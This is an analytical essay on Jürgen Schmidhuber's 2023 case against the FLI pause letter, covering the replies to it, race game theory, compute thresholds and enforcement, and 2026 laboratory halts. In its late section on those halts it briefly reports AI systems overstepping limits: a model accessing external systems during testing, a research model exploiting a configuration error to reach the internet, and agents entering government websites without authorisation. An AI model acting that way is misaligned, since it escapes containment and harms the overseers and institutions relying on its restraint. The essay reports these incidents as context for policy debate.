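# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2023 case against an AI pause, and the replies to it

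## What Schmidhuber said in 2023, and what he was answering

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, opposed the proposal in an op-ed that April and in several interviews over the next two months. He argued that companies and governments would not stop even if asked, that a country that did stop would lose ground to those that did not, and that AI's dangers were too small and its benefits too large to justify stopping. The first claim is a forecast, the second concerns strategy, and the third depends on values and on the size of a risk, so each needs different evidence.

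"Pause" and "moratorium" both mean a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, whether laboratories agree to it or governments impose it. FLI said explicitly that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general.

### The pause letter

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was for all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4 was then eight days old. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Schmidhuber would answer both the call for a voluntary pause and the call for a compulsory one.

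FLI also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments would start work on measures including new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and a way of tracking large stocks of computing power. FLI quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

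FLI wanted to halt frontier training runs, which aim to produce a model at least as strong as any in existence. A laboratory trains a language model by running an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly changing those numbers slightly so that the network predicts the text better. For the strongest models this takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months, and only a few organisations can pay for it. People could have kept using ChatGPT throughout the pause, and most researchers could have continued their work.

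The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague, since nobody can measure a model's power before it exists. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested instead pausing training runs whose total computation exceeded some threshold, but named no figure. FLI also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would direct political will towards them.

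Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The count was 27,565 on 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute's web page later showed 31,810. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed.

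The early list of signatories was unreliable. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that people had shared the letter on social media before its release and that someone had added false names. The signatories also did not all share a single view. FLI's staff had written the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

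### Schmidhuber's position in 2023

Schmidhuber is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in the 1990s. It lets a neural network carry information across a long sequence, such as a sentence or a recording of speech, where earlier networks lost the beginning before they reached the end. By the mid-2010s, according to KAUST's *Professor Jürgen Schmidhuber appointed as the Director*, Google was using LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones and for translation, and Apple and Amazon were using it in their voice assistants. KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, made him director of its AI initiative from October 2021. He was also co-founder and chief scientist of NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano whose stated aim in 2023 was to build the first practical general-purpose AI. (The European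 Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a later profile, has him as the company's former president.)

Schmidhuber therefore had a professional and commercial interest in the work continuing uninterrupted. That does not affect whether his claims are true, and some signatories also had commercial interests. Emad Mostaque, for example, was running the AI company Stability AI when he signed.

### The statements, April to June

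Schmidhuber's op-ed, *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, came first. Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, published it on 14 April 2023. His main point was that many researchers, companies and governments would ignore the letter completely. He mentioned that he had signed earlier open letters warning about AI weapons, but he objected to the repeated use of "we" in FLI's letter. He wrote that if you ask ten people what is good, you will hear ten opinions, some of them incompatible. He made the same objection to the moratorium that governments were supposed to impose, because Great Power A would reason that if it held back, Great Power B would go ahead, perhaps in secret.

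He already had some evidence for the prediction. A week earlier, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) had listed Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, among the leaders who would not comply.

Schmidhuber then turned to Switzerland, which in 2020 published more papers per head at the major AI conferences than any other country. He wrote that a moratorium "would only hurt its competitiveness". This argument depends on other countries carrying on, because a halt that bound everyone would give no rival a chance to overtake the Swiss. Most of the rest of the op-ed is about the origins and limits of ChatGPT. He thought language models were not yet good at the long chains of reasoning that mathematicians do, but he expected rapid progress there.

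The op-ed does not argue that AI is safe, apart from remarking that progress will make life easier for many people. Someone who read only this text could think Schmidhuber feared AI and had no hope of stopping it.

His interview with The Guardian in early May rules out that reading. As Fox News reported it, he repeated his prediction ("You cannot stop it") and his reason, that countries with different goals would not join a moratorium, but he now added that nobody should try to stop it. He said that in 95% of cases, AI research is about making human lives longer, healthier and easier. Bad actors could use the same tools, he said, but others could use them against the bad actors. He was much more worried about nuclear bombs than about "the new little dangers of AI that we see now". The 95% is a figure of speech, and it describes researchers' aims rather than what their systems might do.

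Later in May, Schmidhuber spoke to Hessie Jones for Forbes. A critic summarised the interview the following week, and because the summary is hostile, it deserves some caution. According to it, Schmidhuber expected AIs to become smarter than people soon, to set their own goals and eventually to spread through the universe, and he thought that those who warned of disaster mostly wanted publicity. He also repeated his point about the missing "we". The charge about motives and the scale of the forecast were new. He was calm even though he expected AI to surpass people, unlike sceptics who doubted that machines would ever match them.

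By his next long interview, recorded on 15 June for the programme Machine Learning Street Talk, more letters had appeared. At the end of May, the heads of the leading AI laboratories had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the programme's notes, Scarfe and Duggar's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2023), he called all these letters "weird" and suspected some of their writers of seeking attention. He said that the development of AI "cannot be stopped but it can be channeled", and that commercial incentives already channel it towards AI that is good for people. He granted that nobody can prove we will be safe forever. He also supported research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, though he saw limits to how far anyone could control the goals of very advanced systems. This was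 a weaker claim about danger than the one he made in May, because it allowed for some risk and denied only that the risk justified stopping.

His position has changed little since 2023. In a January 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he still dismissed fears of a conflict between humans and AI.

### The argument in numbered steps

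Schmidhuber never laid out his case formally, and no single statement contains all of it. The rough summary that follows combines the op-ed and the interviews.

The feasibility claim, which is a prediction:

1. The pause that FLI asked for requires all the leading laboratories to stop, or governments to make them stop.
2. People, companies and governments have incompatible ideas of what is good, so there is no "we" that could take such a decision.
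3. Many of them will therefore ignore the request, and countries with different goals will not join a moratorium.
4. So the pause will not happen.

The advantage claim, which is about strategy:

5. A government that stops cannot be sure that its rivals have stopped, since one of them may carry on in secret.
6. Whoever carries on gains an advantage over whoever stops.
7. So a country that stops harms itself.

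The danger claim, which is about values and risk:

8. Nearly all AI research aims at longer, healthier and easier lives, and commercial incentives favour AI that is good for people.
9. Bad actors can misuse AI, but others can use it against them.
10. The dangers of AI now in view are small beside the danger of nuclear weapons.
11. So the dangers do not justify giving up the benefits, and nobody should try to stop.

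If the advantage claim is right, it supports the feasibility claim, because steps 5 to 7 give governments a motive to behave as step 3 predicts. But the feasibility claim does not depend on it, since a laboratory might ignore the letter simply to make money, without considering foreign rivals. Step 7 also does not settle whether a joint pause is a bad idea. It concerns a country that stops without knowing what the others are doing, whereas FLI asked for a pause that all the key actors would join and could verify.

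The larger gap is between step 4 and step 11. The fact that people will not do something does not show that they should not do it, or even that asking them is pointless. Getting from the prediction to the advice requires a further premise, such as "a call for a pause that does not bring about a pause does no good". Schmidhuber came close to this when he wrote that the letter would have no significant impact. Bengio, at least, would have rejected it. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed to alert the public to the need to slow the acceleration of AI, and a letter with that purpose could succeed even if every laboratory went on training.

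The danger claim matters most. If it is true, there would be no reason to pause even if everyone were willing, so the other two claims hardly matter. But steps 1 to 7 describe a serious predicament if the danger claim is false.

Geoffrey Hinton held a similar view. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the interview reported in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said he was among those who think the risk is existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and close enough to require hard work now, but he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". He had given his reasons a few days before at a conference in the United States. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that stopping might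 be rational but expecting it was naive, because Google competes with Microsoft and the United States with China. He was hopeful that countries could cooperate against an AI takeover, since it would be bad for all of them.

Hinton accepts the feasibility claim and does not entirely reject the others. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him as telling CNN that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't", which is at least the beginning of the advantage claim. In a tweet of 5 May, Hinton wrote that the possible benefits were great enough to continue development, provided that comparable resources went into safety. He agreed with Schmidhuber about the benefits but disagreed about the danger, so the danger claim evidently has two halves that can be held separately.

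In early April, a week before Schmidhuber's op-ed, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". He shared the advantage claim, but Prakash reported that he thought the fears might be understated rather than exaggerated, because large language models were showing behaviour that nobody understood. He also worried about a race to the bottom in which companies rush out products without knowing what they are doing. He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. In the meantime he preferred to let the industry write its own rules, because very few people in government understood the technology.

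## Whether companies and governments could agree to stop

Schmidhuber's forecast that people would ignore the pause letter rests on his claim that there is no "we" with whom everyone identifies. He wrote that Great Powers C, D and E would reason just as A and B do, and noted how much conflict there is among the people involved. Each additional party makes a pause less likely, because a single refusal by anyone able to train a frontier model breaks it. Suppose there are five such parties and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten parties it is about 11%. Schmidhuber could therefore believe that most laboratories and governments would agree and still expect no pause.

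Schmidhuber's statements mix three claims: that companies and governments will not stop, that they cannot, and, in his remark about rivals carrying on in secret, that nobody could enforce a signed agreement. The first is a forecast, but the second needs an argument that no agreement is possible, and disagreement about what is good does not provide one. The parties to a treaty only have to prefer it to having no treaty, each for its own reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible ideas of what is good in 1963, when they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from fallout that drifts across borders, and a treaty on AI training would need a comparable way to detect violations.

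### The size of the pool

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that its request concerned only "a very small pool of actors". By the arithmetic above, three parties that were each 80% likely to agree would have a 51% chance of all agreeing. FLI also disputed the assumption that each party decides independently. It believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If that is right, their decisions depend on one another, and multiplying separate probabilities understates the chance of agreement.

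In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said only that it believed companies and governments could agree to stop. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, gave some support for this belief that September, when he told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone. He also said that he had never expected FLI's open letter to stop the companies, but that it had achieved more than he had hoped, since the US Senate had called technology executives to hearings and the British government was organising a summit on AI safety.

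Organisers of a failed campaign have a reason to describe its aim differently afterwards. In its answers of 31 March, FLI had said "the central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate, although it also mentioned political will. Tegmark may well have been privately pessimistic all along, but FLI asked for a pause, and Schmidhuber's prediction about that was correct.

The number of developers able to build powerful AI has also grown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Several of the other leading laboratories are now Chinese.

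### Asilomar, cloning and the germline

FLI's main precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. The previous year, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories largely complied. About 140 people then met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976.

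The people who had to agree to the 1974 moratorium were mostly academic biologists. Many of them depended on the same public funder, and all of them wanted to publish, which anyone who broke the moratorium could not have done with the results. Hardly any money was at stake, since Genentech, the company that began the biotechnology industry, did not open until 1976. But in 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, and outsiders did not find out for months. AI laboratories in 2023 resembled the insulin groups much more than the biologists of 1974. They had investors and paying customers, and they no longer published the details of their best models.

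FLI's pause letter also gave the examples of human cloning and human germline modification, which means changing DNA that a person's children will inherit. Many governments had to agree to stop these, and a good number have passed bans. But no large industry wanted to clone people, so governments gave up little by passing the bans. Breaches are also hard to detect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

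The case of He Jiankui supports both sides. One researcher with modest means broke a worldwide norm in secret, as Schmidhuber would expect. But Chinese authorities and Western scientists both condemned him, without first having to agree on what is good. A frontier training run is also much harder to hide than a fertility treatment, because it needs thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. The precedents show that people with different values can agree to hold off, at least when they give up little by doing so, but none of them involved companies giving up a product on which they had staked their future.

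### The letters against AI weapons

Schmidhuber did not name the letters against AI weapons that he had signed. The best-known such letter, which FLI published in 2015, called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Such a ban requires states to agree, and every step of his argument seems to apply to it. Governments differ about what is good for them. Great Power A will fear that Great Power B is secretly building the weapons, and it has more reason to fear this than it does with chatbots, because armies routinely hide what they build.

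Schmidhuber could answer that he signed the weapons letter hoping it would work and learned from what happened. The op-ed allows this reading, because he introduces the subject with "in the past". He could also say that a letter may be worth signing even if governments ignore it, but that would apply to the pause letter too. His most natural defence is that autonomous weapons do mostly harm, whereas AI in general does mostly good. That may be true, but it is a claim about how dangerous AI is. If that was why he treated the two letters differently, his main objection to the pause was not that it would fail.

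States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. According to a notice of 28 September 2026 from the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty at the convention's review conference that November. Yet under the same convention and consensus rule, states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them. The absence of a "we" makes such agreements slow and rare, which is a weaker conclusion than Schmidhuber's.

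### Enforcement and the price of computing

FLI had suggested a compute threshold, which limits the total computation in a training run, because most researchers regard this total as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be. The European Union has since taken up the idea in its AI Act of 2024, which imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations because it presumes they pose a systemic risk. A threshold is at least definite, and a company knows before it starts a run whether it will cross it.

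How long a threshold stays useful depends on the price of computing, and Schmidhuber has a rule for that. In *The Father of Generative AI Without Turing Award* (2024), an interview with the Chinese technology publication Jazzyear, he called himself the biggest fan of an old scaling law by which computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. He dates it from 1941, when Konrad Zuse completed the first working general-purpose computer. If a run costs C₀ today, the same run will cost

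C(t) = C₀ × 10^(−t/5)

after t years. A run that costs $100 million now would cost about $79 million after six months, a saving of a fifth. After five years it would cost $10 million, and after ten years $1 million.

At this rate, a cost of $100 million falls to $79 million in six months, which few additional companies could afford. In ten years it falls to $1 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford, and FLI's reply about the small pool would no longer hold. Schmidhuber welcomed this, concluding that everybody will profit from cheap AI, not just a few big companies. But anyone enforcing a ban would also have to treat everybody as a possible violator. A fixed threshold therefore suits the short pause FLI wanted much better than a ban meant to last decades.

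Better methods make the problem worse, because they let a developer do more with the same computation. FLI did not ask researchers to stop looking for such methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed just below the threshold throughout the six months would have ended up with a distinctly better model than the threshold allowed at the start.

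In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to deal with both problems in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to keep it at a declared site where inspectors could check its use.

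The two limits work together because sixteen H100s at ordinary efficiency would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat with an undeclared cluster of that size would make little progress. But sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and by Schmidhuber's rule the same computing power would cost $5,000 in 2035. Inspectors would then be looking for machines as cheap as a good workstation, so Scher and colleagues would also have them track new chips from the factory onwards.

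The main weakness of their plan is that research is much harder to police than data centres. A better training method fits on a few sheets of paper and leaves no trace until somebody uses it, while chips fill buildings and draw power. Scher and colleagues would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, which goes far beyond anything in the pause letter. They concede that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

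A pause looks difficult but possible to enforce, and it gets harder to enforce each year it is delayed. In 2023, verification was probably the smallest obstacle, because there were few laboratories to check and the pause would have lasted six months.

### What the laboratories did

No pause followed the letter. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but OpenAI had set that timetable itself, and he criticised the letter. Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Within a year of the letter, Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4.

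FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, asked for more than the 2023 pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, who had called the 2023 pause unrealistic, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Such people would certainly disagree about what is good, but they all signed the same statement. They did not have to agree on where to set a threshold or who would inspect, however, and the companies continued training.

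The first halts came from inside the companies, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, of 18 August, described two recent developments that had worried the company. These were an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety rules. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success.

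Altman then considered something closer to FLI's request. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but that consensus might be hard to reach. No joint pause followed, but OpenAI stopped alone on 20 September, this time halting both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, connected the decision with AI agents that had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI gave a more specific cause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, monitors had caught a research model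 exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic's halt had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay announcing that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. One reader asked in the comments whether outsiders could tell this pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, when the chips go to other work. Another answered that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure is a real safeguard, but it falls far short of the "public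 and verifiable" pause in the 2023 letter.

The six-week delay may also have achieved little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model of AI progress shows dangerous capabilities arriving a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks because Anthropic's research and development continue in the meantime. The group also looked at Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept doing this, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. On this estimate, the shorter wait gains more time because it interrupts the work that speeds up all the rest.

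These numbers come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and they describe 2026, when AI systems do a good deal of the research themselves. But they suggest that FLI's proposed six-month pause, which covered training but not research, might have delayed dangerous systems by much less than six months, even if everyone had complied.

The halts of 2026 refute the most sweeping version of the feasibility claim, that no company will ever stop a frontier run while its rivals carry on. OpenAI did so, at what it called "a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But Schmidhuber predicted that companies and governments would ignore other people's requests to stop, and these companies acted on their own judgement, for weeks rather than months. OpenAI had resumed training before Anthropic's delay began.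 Nobody has yet seen two leading laboratories stop because each knew that the other would, which is what a general pause requires.

Amodei does not regard his delay as a step towards a pause. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, and he gives none for thinking it infeasible. Lifland disagrees on both counts, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

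OpenAI has moved some way towards a common rule. In a policy statement, it promised to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a laboratory have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. Constantin reports that they argued cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind, much as FLI had argued in 2023.

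Their measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity applies to the result rather than the resources used, so unlike a compute threshold, it would catch a developer who had found a better method. It would be easier to evade in other ways, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, and an outsider can check the score only with access to the model. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

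## Whether whoever pauses loses to rivals

Schmidhuber argued in 2023 that whoever pauses loses to rivals, and he made the point about Great Powers A and B and about Switzerland. Altman and Brockman later made the same argument about companies, saying that cautious laboratories would fall behind. Pausing puts someone at a disadvantage only if others keep working, so the argument counts against a pause by all key actors only if one of them refuses or cheats. If one openly refuses, the others can see it and resume work after losing only a few weeks. Secret cheating does more damage because it can last as long as the pause.

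Switzerland is a poor example of a country that would lose to rivals by pausing, because no Swiss laboratory was close to training a model stronger than GPT-4. The researchers whose conference papers Schmidhuber had cited could have kept writing them. Even Apertus, the large language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, was trained with only about a third of the computation that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. A pause would have held up OpenAI and Google and left the Swiss free to gain on them. Schmidhuber's warning about Swiss competitiveness applies much better to a general ban on AI research, or perhaps to a hastily drafted law that accidentally covered smaller projects.

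### A worked example

The argument is stronger for great powers, and an example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows why. Two powers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or to race. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to A and then to B, using illustrative numbers.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

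If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing, so it races. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. A promise to pause does not help, because each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

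Many of the signatories worried that racing could cause a disaster, such as the loss of control over an AI system, and the table leaves this out. Suppose such a disaster happens with probability q if at least one side races, and lowers each side's payoff by 10 regardless of who caused it. Each side's average payoff then falls by 10q in every outcome except the joint pause.

| | B pauses | B races |
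|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −10q, 5 − 10q |
| A races | 5 − 10q, −10q | 1 − 10q, 1 − 10q |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause when 3 is more than 5 − 10q, or when q is above 0.2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because the danger exists anyway and racing earns 1 more. So when q is above 0.2, the powers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it does not.

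If A thinks B will pause with probability t, pausing is the better choice for A when t is greater than 1/(10q − 1). A has to be about 67% sure that B will pause when q is 0.25, 50% sure when q is 0.3, and 25% sure when q is 0.5. So the more dangerous a race looks, the less a government needs to trust its rival, and the more gaps in the inspections it can tolerate.

The example so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 25% with one racer and 40% with two. If B is racing, A gets −2.5 by pausing and −3 by racing, because the extra danger lowers A's payoff by 1.5 and racing raises it by only 1. If B is pausing, A gets 3 by pausing and 2.5 by racing. Pausing is now A's best choice whatever B does, so the fear that B is cheating gives A no reason to race.

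The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the loss is C instead of 10, the threshold of 0.2 becomes 2/C. A 15% risk leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place if the loss is 10, but not if it is 20. For someone who counts human extinction as a loss of 1,000, a 0.2% risk is enough to remove the dilemma. Whether a government faces a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what it believes about the danger, so the advantage claim depends on the danger claim. Schmidhuber's Great Power A, which thinks only about falling behind, already shares his view of the danger.

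*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that states face a trust dilemma (another name for the assurance game). A state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but that is also when the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy are highest. The argument's weak point is that a government may expect its own engineers to keep control, and so focus on the military advantage and overlook the risks.

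*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes a 15% risk of catastrophe from surveys of experts and examines how states weigh ruin against a rival's victory. Two governments can agree that a race will probably end in ruin and still race if each fears the other's head start more than ruin. So convincing a government that the danger is real may not be enough to stop it from racing.

### The signatories' replies

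The Future of Life Institute answered the worry about other countries in two sentences. One said that nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, super-powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. If so, the 5 for racing alone in the example is an illusion. That may be true if the race continues until such systems exist, but it is doubtful for six months in 2023. A company that trained one more model that summer could expect to sell it, and the risk of losing control of some later model would hardly have deterred it. The other sentence said that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. This reply does not depend on any view of the danger, and it can be checked against figures on the gap between countries.

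Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, argued in a TIME essay at the end of May 2023 that one side can at least get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

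The sprinter in Grace's example mistakenly treats his own sprint as a substitute for Bob's. Unless it keeps Bob off the ice, two people are now running on it, as in the version of the example where the danger rises from 25% to 40%. The example fits AI less well in another respect, because Grace's riches are abundant and latecomers lose little, while a government may think that coming second means living under the winner's rules. Grace allowed for this. Her list of things that change the game includes whether second place is a small loss or a major disaster, how much going slower improves safety, and how far one party's precautions protect everyone. She also noted that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that the researchers and investors who set the pace may care a great deal.

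Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered the objection that the companies are racing, whatever anyone calls it, by arguing that people can race when it is not in their interest. She imagined several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the contents first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing another city pull one in is not a good reason to want one. Schmidhuber did not separate the claim that Great Powers A and B will race from the claim that a country that stops harms itself, and he may be right about the first but wrong about the second.

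Geoffrey Miller, an American psychologist who signed the letter, replied that Americans had justified building the atomic bomb in the 1940s by saying that Germany would otherwise build it, and the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s by pointing to the Soviet Union. In his view, neither country was anywhere near building one, and the United States exaggerated the threat and was itself the bad actor. He thought the AI industry was now doing the same with China, and imposing the risk on the 96% of people who are not American.

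Miller is right about Germany, which never came close to building an atomic bomb. American investigators had largely established this by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. But he is wrong about the Soviet Union, which tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, though the Soviet design was cruder. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet case is close to what Schmidhuber feared from Great Power B.

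Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Germany, signed the letter but also worried about competitiveness. In the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*, he said he hoped the pause would show where current systems were weak and what regulation they needed. He wanted the European Union to spend about 10 billion euros on a public AI centre, a "CERN for AI" open to the whole world. When asked whether Europe could still catch up, he pointed to Airbus, which most experts had expected to fail against Boeing.

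Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A six-month pause hardly matters on that timescale, and Europe's problem in 2023 was a lack of money and computing power. Hoos named Microsoft and Google as the leading firms. They had the most to lose from a pause and anyone behind them stood to gain, which may be one reason a European could find the idea more appealing.

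### What governments believe

Schmidhuber has a good answer to these replies. The signatories may be right about the danger, but the governments that would have to impose the moratorium may not share their estimate. Suppose A puts q at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.05. B expects 4.5 from racing alone and 3 from a joint pause, so it races despite A's fear of disaster, and A can predict this. Unless a second racer adds much to the danger, A's best response is to race too.

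American policy supports Schmidhuber, because it follows the reasoning he attributed to Great Power A. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Lawfare, begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Vice President JD Vance has also raised concerns about the consequences of an American pause.

It is less clear whether Great Power B reasons in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. It warns that the United States could lose such a race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or build something that escapes human control. If China is not trying to get there first, then Great Power A has no rival in the race, just as the Manhattan Project had none after 1944. But a government's public statements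 are weak evidence of what it is doing in secret.

### Whether six months is long enough to catch up

If the leaders stop for six months and everyone else continues at the leaders' old pace, the gap shrinks by six months. FLI's claim therefore holds if the gap was well over six months.

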